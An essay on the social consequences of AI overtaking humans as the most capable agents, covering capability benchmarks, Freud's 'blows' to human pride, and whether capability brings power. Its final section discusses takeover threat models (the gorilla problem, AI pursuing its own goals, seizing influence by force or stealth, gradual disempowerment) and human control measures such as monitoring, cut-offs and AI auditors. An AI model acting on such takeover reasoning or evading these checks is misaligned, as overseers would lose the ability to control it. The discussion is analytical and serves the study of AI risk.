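# Losing human primacy: the social consequences of no longer being the most capable agents

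## What does human primacy mean, and how much of it is left?

Human primacy is the position of humans as the most capable agents on Earth, which they have held for all of recorded history. No other animal plans a harvest, builds a port or writes a law, though some are stronger or faster or have a keener sense of smell. Over the past decade or so, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does things that once required a human mind, has matched or passed people in a growing number of fields. Researchers in several disciplines study the consequences. AI researchers and political theorists ask whether people will continue to direct events. Psychologists and sociologists study how people react when machines outperform them, and what happens to groups that lose their rank. Philosophers ask whether human worth ever depended on being the best at anything.

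Much of the writing on human primacy conflates capability, influence and status. Capability is what an agent can do, measured by its performance on tasks. Influence is the ability to steer what happens, by force, money, votes, labour or persuasion. Status is the esteem and deference that others grant a person or group.

A tractor shows that capability can exist without influence or status. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts over a working day, so a 100-horsepower tractor, at roughly 75,000 watts, supplies as much power as a thousand labourers. Yet it has no influence, because it owns nothing, has no vote and goes where the driver steers it. It has no status either, since nobody defers to it. Tractors did change people's standing relative to one another, as farmers who could afford one gained and many ploughmen lost their wages.

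A tractor is also a tool, not an agent. An agent pursues a goal and chooses its own steps. Tools have outdone people at single tasks for thousands of years without threatening human primacy, because only people chose what to do with them. Current AI systems can work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans, runs software and checks its results, sometimes working for days.

Human primacy has three parts, and humans have lost different amounts of each. Intelligence means performance on cognitive tasks. Strength covers both bodily power and the power to coerce. Culture means making, selecting and passing on ideas, art and norms.

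### Intelligence

Until about 2015, it was easy to name mental tasks that most people could do and machines could not, such as recognising an object in a photograph or transcribing speech. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, found that the list of such tasks was no longer clear or stable. The tests had also changed, from comparing specialised programs with ordinary people to comparing general-purpose systems with experts.

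The best-known attempt to put the comparison in numbers comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its measure, the time horizon, expresses the difficulty of what a model can do in units of human working time. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes a human t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the curve has the form

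p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and that point is the 50% time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. It doubles about every 3.6 months.

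A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals METR compares models with have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

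The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better known than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

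Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to what readers infer from the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he discusses the estimated horizon of some 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. He points out that the estimate is for 50% success, a low rate for anyone who needs reliable work, and that the tasks are software tasks. At 80% success, the model's horizon was about four hours. Both points are right, and METR makes them itself, but neither gives a reason to expect the growth to stop.

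Forecasting is a useful second case because it requires judgement about politics, economics and many other subjects, and forecasts can be scored against what happens. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported the following month. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives a closer comparison, between the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 in spring 2025.

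Machines have also become good at learning new things on the spot, which sceptics long treated as something only humans could do. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar environments, where they have to explore and work out what to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's autumn 2026 model announcement, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In mathematics, AI has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi noted in *AI #196*.

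Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on ordinary work by giving them tasks from its own staff's work and marking the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

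OpenAI published similar figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve the models to users.

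The investor and author Ramez Naam takes such data as proof that the famous charts mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculated that at 80% success the real task horizon is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous assignments. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. These results depend heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50% success, OpenAI's figures point to a horizon of a few hours, still far below 27 hours. The gap is large at either success rate, and Naam finds that it is widening.

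METR's latest tests suggest that the gap comes from how easily work can be marked. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A typical METR task is fully specified and comes with a test for whether the answer is right. Much of the work at Epoch or OpenAI requires knowing what colleagues need, which result matters and when a first attempt is not good enough. Developers can train a model hard on the first kind of work because a computer can mark it, while the second kind is slow and expensive to mark. Forecasting fits this pattern because it takes judgement but every question is eventually scored. People may not keep their lead in open-ended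 work, however. On evaluation design, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones "borderline above the bar".

### Strength

Machines overtook humans in physical power during the industrial revolution. Steam engines, and later petrol and electric motors, took over pumping, hauling, lifting and ploughing, and people today do not see these machines as rivals. Since then, human physical power has come mainly from controlling machines.

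Humans kept one large physical advantage, manual skill in places not set up for robots, but it is shrinking. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. General-purpose models are also starting to control robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robots.

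These results also show how much robots still can't do. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, so a person on a busy line would regularly have to correct parts, and a factory is about the easiest setting for a robot, with the same parts under the same lights all day. RoboDojo is a simulation, and even there the best general model loses more than a third of the marks. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic on a video of its model's robots solving a puzzle cube, drawing a picture and unscrewing a bottle cap. Most small children can unscrew a bottle cap, yet the demonstration included it alongside a cube that most adults can't solve. Humanoid robots, the two-legged machines that several companies are building for warehouses and homes, face the hardest version of the problem because they must keep their balance, handle soft and fragile things and cope with a room that looks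 different every day.

The power to coerce is closely related to influence and easily confused with it. A missile can do great damage, but whoever can credibly threaten to launch it has the influence. Human soldiers have long been weaker than their weapons, but autonomous weapons change how much of the decision to attack stays with a person. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a human command to fire. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described the use there of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a data link to its operator, though the panel left open whether it had killed anyone in that mode. People still decide where such weapons go and what counts as a target, but the speed of the fighting pushes them to decide earlier and in more general terms.

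People can now also use software to coerce, because an intruder who can break into a hospital's or power company's systems can threaten it. Machines are already strong in this area. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI released the model only to approved security customers. That restriction is an example of humans keeping influence over a capability that few of them could match.

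### Culture

Machines make a large share of new culture by volume. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-writing detector on 65,000 English-language web articles from January 2020 to May 2025 and classed about half of the newest ones as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is rough. In November 2025, the music streaming service Deezer announced that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of new uploads. Both figures are at least a year old, and the shares have probably risen since.

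Machine-made work gets a smaller share of attention than of output. Graphite found that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. On Deezer, machine-made tracks drew only about 0.5% of listening, and the company judged most of that fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties. Much of the machine-made work in those counts of output had almost no audience, so they are a poor guide to how much of culture is machine-made.

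Writing quality is harder to judge, because a novel can't be marked right or wrong. Zvi, who writes favourably about the newest models' abilities in science and programming, still calls them "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but models also fall short on research tasks that depend on taste.

Making things is only the first part of culture. Machines have had a large role in selection for years, since recommendation software ranks what people see on video, music and social media services. Their role in passing culture on is growing, as people ask chatbots questions they used to take to a teacher, a parent or a book. Setting norms remains the most human part. Parliaments, courts, congregations and families still decide what people may and may not do, and people at AI companies write the rules of conduct for the models.

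### Does it make sense to rank humans and machines at all?

Everything so far assumes that we can compare the intelligence of people and machines, which many writers doubt. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can at most rank models. A model that scores higher than another is probably better at the underlying skill, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. A small gain on a test may accompany a large gain in practice, or the reverse. So a claim such as "AI is now twice as intelligent as people" has no clear meaning.

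Even the ranking of agents by capability depends on the subject. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167. If a single scale can't consistently rank two fairly similar models, it is unlikely to rank a model against a person. METR expects AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

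A deeper doubt is that a contest between one model and one person leaves out most of what made humans dominant. Nobody knows how to make a tractor from scratch, because that knowledge is spread over miners, metallurgists, toolmakers and accountants, and over books by people long dead. Human intelligence is also embodied. People learn what "heavy" or "slippery" means by handling things, and a test on a screen measures little of this. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) adds that, historically, people have kept contributing as AI systems learned more, but their contribution has moved, mostly to places that benchmarks do not record.

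The usual reply is to set the word "intelligence" aside. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, notes that Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and proposes asking instead what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. These are the right questions for most social consequences. A firm that can buy good political forecasts from a machine does not care whether the machine understands politics, and the human forecaster loses the contract either way.

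The point about collective ability is weaker than it looks, because machines also learn from the written record of human culture and can work in groups. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helper agents for eight days and produced a working operating system, starting from an empty folder. The point about bodies is stronger, as the bottle cap example shows.

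But this reply is limited, because test performance matters for consequences only if the test tasks resemble real-world tasks, and the results from Epoch and OpenAI show how much the two can differ. The Obsolete excerpt grants that automating 99.9% of a process can be very different from automating all of it, since someone must still do the rest.

Primacy does not require a single scale of capability. An agent that does better than another at every task is more capable however the tasks are weighted, and establishing this only requires ranking the agents on each task. Humans used to outperform everything else that could pursue a goal at nearly every task. They no longer do, because AI agents now beat the best humans at many cognitive tasks. But AI systems do not outperform humans at every task.

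As of late 2026, machines outperform people in raw physical power, many well-specified programming tasks and much of mathematics. The lead is contested in forecasting, research and everyday writing. People are still better at open-ended work that depends on context and taste, and at handling objects in unfamiliar places, and they still set the norms.

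## Is AI the latest in a series of blows to human pride?

Several writers expect machines that outdo people to hurt human pride much as the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin did. Sigmund Freud made a list of such injuries in 1917. Whether AI belongs on the list depends on whether the earlier discoveries really hurt people's pride, and on how closely AI resembles them.

### Freud's three blows

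In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1917) said he thought so many people disliked his theories for emotional rather than intellectual reasons. His explanation starts with libido, his term for the energy of the sexual instinct. He believed that a baby directs all its libido at itself, a state he called narcissism. As the child grows, it directs libido at other people too, but some always remains directed at itself.

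Freud then moved from the individual to the species. Humanity loves itself too, he argued, and its self-love rests on flattering beliefs. A wound is the pain of losing one of them. He counted three:

- The cosmological blow. People thought the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe and took this as a sign that they ruled it. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, so he dated the wound to the time when Copernicus's version won general acceptance.
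- The biological blow. People claimed reason and an immortal soul for themselves and denied both to animals, until Darwin and his colleagues showed that humans descend from animals.
- The psychological blow, which Freud considered the most painful. People believed that they at least governed their own minds. Psychoanalysts taught that nobody can fully tame the sexual impulses and that much of mental life is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house".

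Freud's account of the biological blow distinguishes humans' power over other animals from their self-esteem. He wrote that humans first dominated other animals and only later claimed to be a different kind of being. Darwin ended that claim, but humans remained dominant, and cattle were no better off after On the Origin of Species was published in 1859.

Freud offered no evidence that people had felt wounded, and his reasoning makes criticism easy to dismiss. If people reject psychoanalysis because it hurts their pride, then every objection counts as a sign of hurt pride, including the objection that the evidence for psychoanalysis is poor. Psychologists have since dropped a large part of his theory of the instincts, though they agree that much mental processing is unconscious.

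### From Freud to thinking machines

The mathematician Alan Turing, who laid the theoretical groundwork for computers, expected machines to deliver a similar humiliation. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, Turing (1951) imagined machines that think better than people do. Even if people kept control, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". So he expected that no longer being the most capable would hurt even if people lost no influence. In another talk from about the same time, he went further and said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

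IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads the remark as a joke at the expense of people who feared machines. Turing was probably teasing, but he made the point too often for it to be only a joke. In a 1948 report and a 1950 paper, he listed the wish to believe in human superiority among the objections to thinking machines. He added that intellectuals would feel this wish most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do. Unlike Freud, who wrote about mankind as a whole, Turing expected some people to be hurt more than others.

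The German philosopher Günther Anders described a different feeling in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), the shame people feel before the perfection of things they have made. He called it Promethean shame, after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire for humans. His example was a friend who hid his hands behind his back at a technology exhibition in California in 1942, as if such clumsy instruments did not belong among precise machines. Anders thought people are ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers design a machine for its purpose and can copy it, improve it and replace its parts, while people have to make do with the bodies they were born with.

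A good enough lathe can cause Promethean shame, which requires neither a thinking machine nor the loss of any belief about the cosmos. The idea is hard to test because, as Tian (2026) points out in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Anders did not specify on which qualities people would feel outdone. Drawing on Anders, Tian asked seven language models to rate a human and an AI system. They scored the human about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but this doesn't show whether people feel ashamed.

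Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added machines to Freud's series in a 1967 essay, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which he later expanded into a book. Following the psychologist Jerome Bruner, he described each blow as closing a supposed gap. Copernicus closed the gap between the Earth and the heavens, Darwin the one between humans and animals, and Freud the one between the civilised mind and the primitive or disturbed one. The gap between people and machines remained. Mazlish considered it as false as the others, because humans evolved together with their tools, and he traced the distrust of machines to people's refusal to accept this. He proposed giving up the dividing line. That might help people accept that humans are not unique, but it would do little to help them accept being less capable than machines, since someone can agree that brains and computers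 work on the same principles and still mind being surpassed.

The most prominent recent version is *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026), by Cambria, Mao and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. They argue that AI is displacing humans from their assumed place as the most intelligent beings, which they call "cognitive decentering". In their view, it makes no difference whether AI is conscious, since only performance counts. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr describe a larger blow, a "metaphysical humiliation" that would also end the human monopoly on freedom and moral standing. They leave open whether it will happen, partly because AI may never have experiences. That humiliation remains hypothetical, but humans are already losing their lead in performance, given what machines can now do in mathematics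 and programming.

Cambria and colleagues also inherit the weakness in Freud's argument. They say that some people defensively dismiss AI as a mere tool, while others defensively imagine a rival super-agent and project onto it their fear of losing control. People surely do react in both ways, but either belief could still be correct. Hinton himself has warned since 2023 that AI systems may escape human control, and whether he is right does not depend on his motives.

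### Did Copernicus humble anyone?

Educated people in medieval Europe did not think humans were the cleverest beings in creation. In *The Discarded Image*, his study of the medieval picture of the universe, C. S. Lewis describes the ranking of angels that the Church eventually accepted. Its author, whom scholars call Pseudo-Dionysius, wrote no later than the early sixth century and arranged the angels in nine orders. The upper six attend only to God, while the lower three deal with humans. Only the bottom two, archangels and ordinary angels, appear to individual people.

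Pseudo-Dionysius held that angels are pure minds without bodies. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas added that they grasp truths at once, while humans have to reason step by step. Lewis wrote that modern people, who think in terms of evolution, picture humanity at the top of a staircase, while medieval people pictured it "at the bottom of a stair whose top is invisible with light".

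Europeans therefore believed for centuries that far better minds than human ones existed, and they still thought that humans mattered. Christians had other grounds for thinking so, such as the teaching that God made humans in his image. Lewis's contrast also complicates Freud's account of Darwin. Freud thought the theory of evolution brought humans down to the level of the animals, but on Lewis's staircase they went from the lowest of the rational creatures to the highest living thing anyone knew of. If Lewis is right, the pride that AI might hurt is fairly new.

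The centre of the universe was not a place of honour. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, collected what writers before and after Copernicus said about it. Aristotle taught that heavy matter falls towards the centre, so the coarsest matter ended up there. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that things become darker and more inert closer to the centre. Dante put Satan at the exact midpoint, stuck in ice. The French essayist Montaigne, writing after Copernicus's death, still compared the human home to the lowest storey of a house.

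By this standard, Copernicus promoted the Earth. Galileo was delighted that it was not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". Kepler thought its orbit, with planets on either side, made it the best observation post in the universe, and he felt a little sorry for the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter. Danielson's strongest evidence comes from John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus. In 1640 Wilkins had to answer opponents who argued that the Earth was too vile to be anywhere but the centre, and who therefore can't have feared that moving it would be a demotion.

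The familiar story that Copernicus dethroned humanity dates only from about the 1650s, according to Danielson. Its great populariser was the French writer Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle, who welcomed the blow to human vanity and praised Copernicus for it. Goethe and Freud later repeated the story.

Danielson's evidence comes from learned men, so it doesn't show what ordinary people thought about the centre of the universe. Maimonides also warned his readers not to suppose that the heavenly spheres and the angels existed for their sake, which suggests that some people believed this. The new astronomy also distressed some writers. John Donne lamented that the world was in pieces, and Blaise Pascal was frightened by the silence of infinite space. Danielson takes both as signs of bewilderment, which later readers may have mistaken for a sense of lost importance.

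People also had reasons to oppose Copernicus that had nothing to do with pride. Danielson and Graney (2014) point out that observations supported a rival system by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers could not measure this shift until the 1830s. *The Copernican myths*, by the physicist Mano Singham in Physics Today, also rejects the story of injured pride. Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, replied that Singham had left out facts that favour the popular account. They disagree partly over how early the Catholic Church objected, but even an early objection would not show that churchmen felt demoted, since they were also defending a literal reading of the Bible.

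Freud's cosmological blow probably did not happen as he described, but there is better evidence for the biological one. Critics of Darwin complained that he degraded humanity, and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce ridiculed the theory on those grounds in a debate at Oxford in 1860, although accounts of what was said differ.

### A discovery or a rival?

The blows to human pride that Freud described came from losing illusions. The Earth moved long before Copernicus said so, and humans had animal ancestors long before Darwin. But humans really were the most capable agents on Earth, and AI developers made that less true by building new machines. The belief that the best human minds come near the limit of what is possible is closer to an illusion in Freud's sense. A Go program that DeepMind published in 2017 undermined that belief. It learned the game without any human examples and won 100 games to nil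 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

Cambria and colleagues see another difference in how people experience these blows. Understanding what Copernicus, Darwin or Freud meant for humanity took study, so a farmer in 1600 could live a full life without an opinion on the planets. But people come across AI every day when they translate a letter or ask for advice, and translators encounter it in their jobs.

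She may also lose commissions to it. The discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin did not create competitors for anyone's job, but a more capable machine can reduce people's income and bargaining power, which are forms of influence. It can also lower their status if clients start to defer to the machine. Freud's self-love is humanity's opinion of itself, which is different from both influence and status.

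The contrast is imperfect, because the earlier discoveries did shift influence from some people to others. Cambria and colleagues note that the Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633 partly because Church officials saw a threat to the social and religious order. Over the next few centuries, scientists gained authority over questions that the clergy used to settle. Humanity as a whole kept its power over the rest of nature, but the clergy lost influence, much as Turing expected intellectuals to.

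Whether daily contact with AI worsens the injury to human pride or dulls it is an open question. Dulling is plausible, since hardly anyone feels humbled by a pocket calculator. Cambria and colleagues make a conceptual argument and collected no data, so experiments on how people redefine what is human when machines catch up are a better guide.

### Have people recovered from the earlier blows?

Optimists say people have been through this before. A theologian writing for Worldcrunch says that humanity coped quite well with Freud's three insults, and Cambria and colleagues say that societies eventually absorb such shocks. The theologian gives no evidence, and Cambria and colleagues cite Freud's own lectures and a book of philosophy, neither of which is a study of how societies adjusted.

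Some evidence supports them. Schoolchildren all over the world learn that the Earth goes round the sun, and few seem upset by it. The Catholic Church dropped its ban on Copernican books in the nineteenth century, and in 1996 Pope John Paul II called evolution more than a hypothesis.

But many people have hardly absorbed the blow from Darwin, because they don't believe his theory. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of American adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Their reasons may have more to do with scripture than with pride.

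The theory of evolution also had harmful consequences. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton drew on it when he founded eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, and American states later sterilised some 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Eugenicists used a theory about species to rank their fellow humans, and hurt pride had little to do with it.

The optimists' claim probably can't be tested properly, because nobody surveyed people's self-esteem in 1600 or 1860, and these ideas spread over generations in which industry, war and religious conflict changed daily life far more. At most, the record shows that people can slowly give up a flattering belief about their species and carry on much as before. Heliocentrism took more than a century to win over educated Europeans, whereas AI time horizons have grown many times over in less than two years. A translator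 may also calmly accept that a machine is better at her job, but she still needs another way to earn a living.

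## Does being less capable mean being less powerful?

Alan Turing expected machines to humble people and later to take control. These are separate predictions, because the most capable member of a group is often not the one in charge. The best-known argument that humans would lose influence if they were no longer the most capable compares humans with gorillas.

### The argument from other species

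Campanella (2024) recounts that some ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans then developed much bigger brains, and gorillas now live where people let them. Mountain gorillas, which number a little over 1,000, have recovered since the 1980s because people patrol their forests and treat sick animals. If people had wanted the land for farms instead, the gorillas could not have stopped them.

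Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised the name "gorilla problem" for the possibility that AI could put humans in the same position. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans.
3. So what happens to humans may come to depend on what AI systems want.

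In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the resulting task as keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, which is the strongest form of influence.

Dependence need not be harmful, as the mountain gorillas show. The argument that it will lead to disaster needs a further premise, that AI systems will pursue goals of their own that conflict with human ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo included this premise in his "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He wrote that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If machines become better at this and pursue their own goals instead of obeying, humans may become less powerful than the machines. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher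 who writes about AI risk, often uses a two-sentence version of the argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

One flaw in the comparison with gorillas is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before release. How much this helps depends on how well they can shape what the system does. "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create," Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told reporters in October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

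### Did humans win by being clever?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that individual intelligence explains human dominance. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were few and used stone tools. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, when know-how had accumulated as each generation learned from the last, but brains had not recently grown.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich illustrates this with European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it apparently removed most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers didn't know the method and grew weaker the more they ate. Their companion John King survived because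 the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich also cites experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration. Large gaps in power can also open between groups of equal intelligence, as they did between colonisers and the people they colonised.

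If Henrich is right, a brilliant machine on its own would be as helpless as Burke and Wills. But AI models already draw on humanity's written record. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) also points out that an AI model's learning can spread to other copies at once, while much human knowledge dies with the person who holds it.

This reply works well for skills that a model acquires in training, since every copy has them, but less well for what a single agent learns on the job. Most of that learning disappears unless the agent leaves notes or developers train a later model on its records. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) lists poor long-term memory among AI's remaining weaknesses, though he expects developers to fix it.

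Henrich's objection corrects the first premise but doesn't remove the danger. If humans dominate through numbers, cooperation and shared know-how, AI systems could come to dominate in the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks there could be billions of them within four years, all better than the best humans at everything.

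The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a similar view of human ability but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argued in September 2025 that people are capable because they have mastered their tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI would often make people more capable too. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, especially people who work in teams and use simple software. That prediction now looks doubtful, because the best bots have matched professional forecasters.

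### Can a very capable system have little power?

The cleverest people rarely run countries. Swedish men used to take a cognitive test when they were called up for military service, and Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores to later careers. Members of parliament scored well above the average man but below doctors, whose higher scores do not give them political control of the country.

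Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a separate species and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, even when AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. A system's power depends on what others connect it to and allow it to do. They would limit that power with measures engineers already use for other software, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

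*Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI's Astra model drew a user a schematic of a jet engine but did not produce the engine. Building one would take a factory, tools, suppliers and trained staff, and the columnist expects the model to get stuck at every stage without human help. He adds that the American and Chinese governments, the most powerful bodies on Earth, seem keen to keep their authority.

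The comparison with clever people is weaker than it looks, however, because winning elections is also a capability, and a good doctor may lack it. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including strategy and persuasion. Doctors also face millions of people who are nearly as clever as they are. Humans have far more power than gorillas, even though the most intelligent humans don't always become president.

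The objection works best for influence that others have to grant. A machine can't take a seat in parliament or sign a contract in its own name unless people change the law, however well it would do the job. Seizing influence by force or stealth requires no such permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly accept that human criminals can cause harm with a new technology without the years of reorganisation that businesses need to adopt it. They put their hope in defenders, who can use AI too, and in making society more resilient. The same reasoning applies if the attacker is an AI system, except that defenders might then be relying on similar systems.

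### How do weaker parties direct stronger ones?

Less capable people can have power over more capable ones. Voters dismiss governments that command armies, and babies get their parents out of bed. Shareholders, many of whom couldn't run a small business, give orders to the heads of huge companies.

In 2021 a small investment fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for its board. ExxonMobil's managers, who surely knew more about oil than most of the people voting, opposed them. But several of the largest shareholders backed the fund, and three of its candidates won seats.

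The managers accepted the result because company law gives shareholders the right to elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. If the managers had refused, a court would have ordered them to comply, and the company's banks and staff would soon have stopped taking their instructions. The shareholders' legal rights were backed by judges, officials and police who were together far stronger than any team of managers. It also helped that the board could find others who could do the managers' jobs.

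An AI system that runs part of a company today is in much the same position as those managers. It may do the work better than anyone who supervises it, but it can't defeat the courts and the police. That protection would fail if AI systems became stronger than all the enforcers together, and it could fail earlier if the enforcers came to depend on AI. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to check other AI. Shareholders who can't read a balance sheet can hire an auditor in the same way, but an AI checker would be little use if it were a copy of the system it was checking.

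Workers can put pressure on a stronger employer without relying on law, by withholding the labor it needs. AI systems need electricity and chips, so people could in theory turn them off. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano (2021) gave two reasons to doubt this. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who stop using it have no comparable alternative, and many of them would have to stop together. They may also be unsure whether anything is going wrong. A country that switches off its systems while its rivals keep theirs running takes a further risk. People also lose some of their power to strike if machines replace them in the economy and the state, which is part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

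A baby has no legal knowledge and nothing to withhold, so it relies on care. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build similar care into machines. As the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh describes the proposal, AI systems would have "maternal instincts" and value people's well-being as a mother values her child's, even though the child is far less capable.

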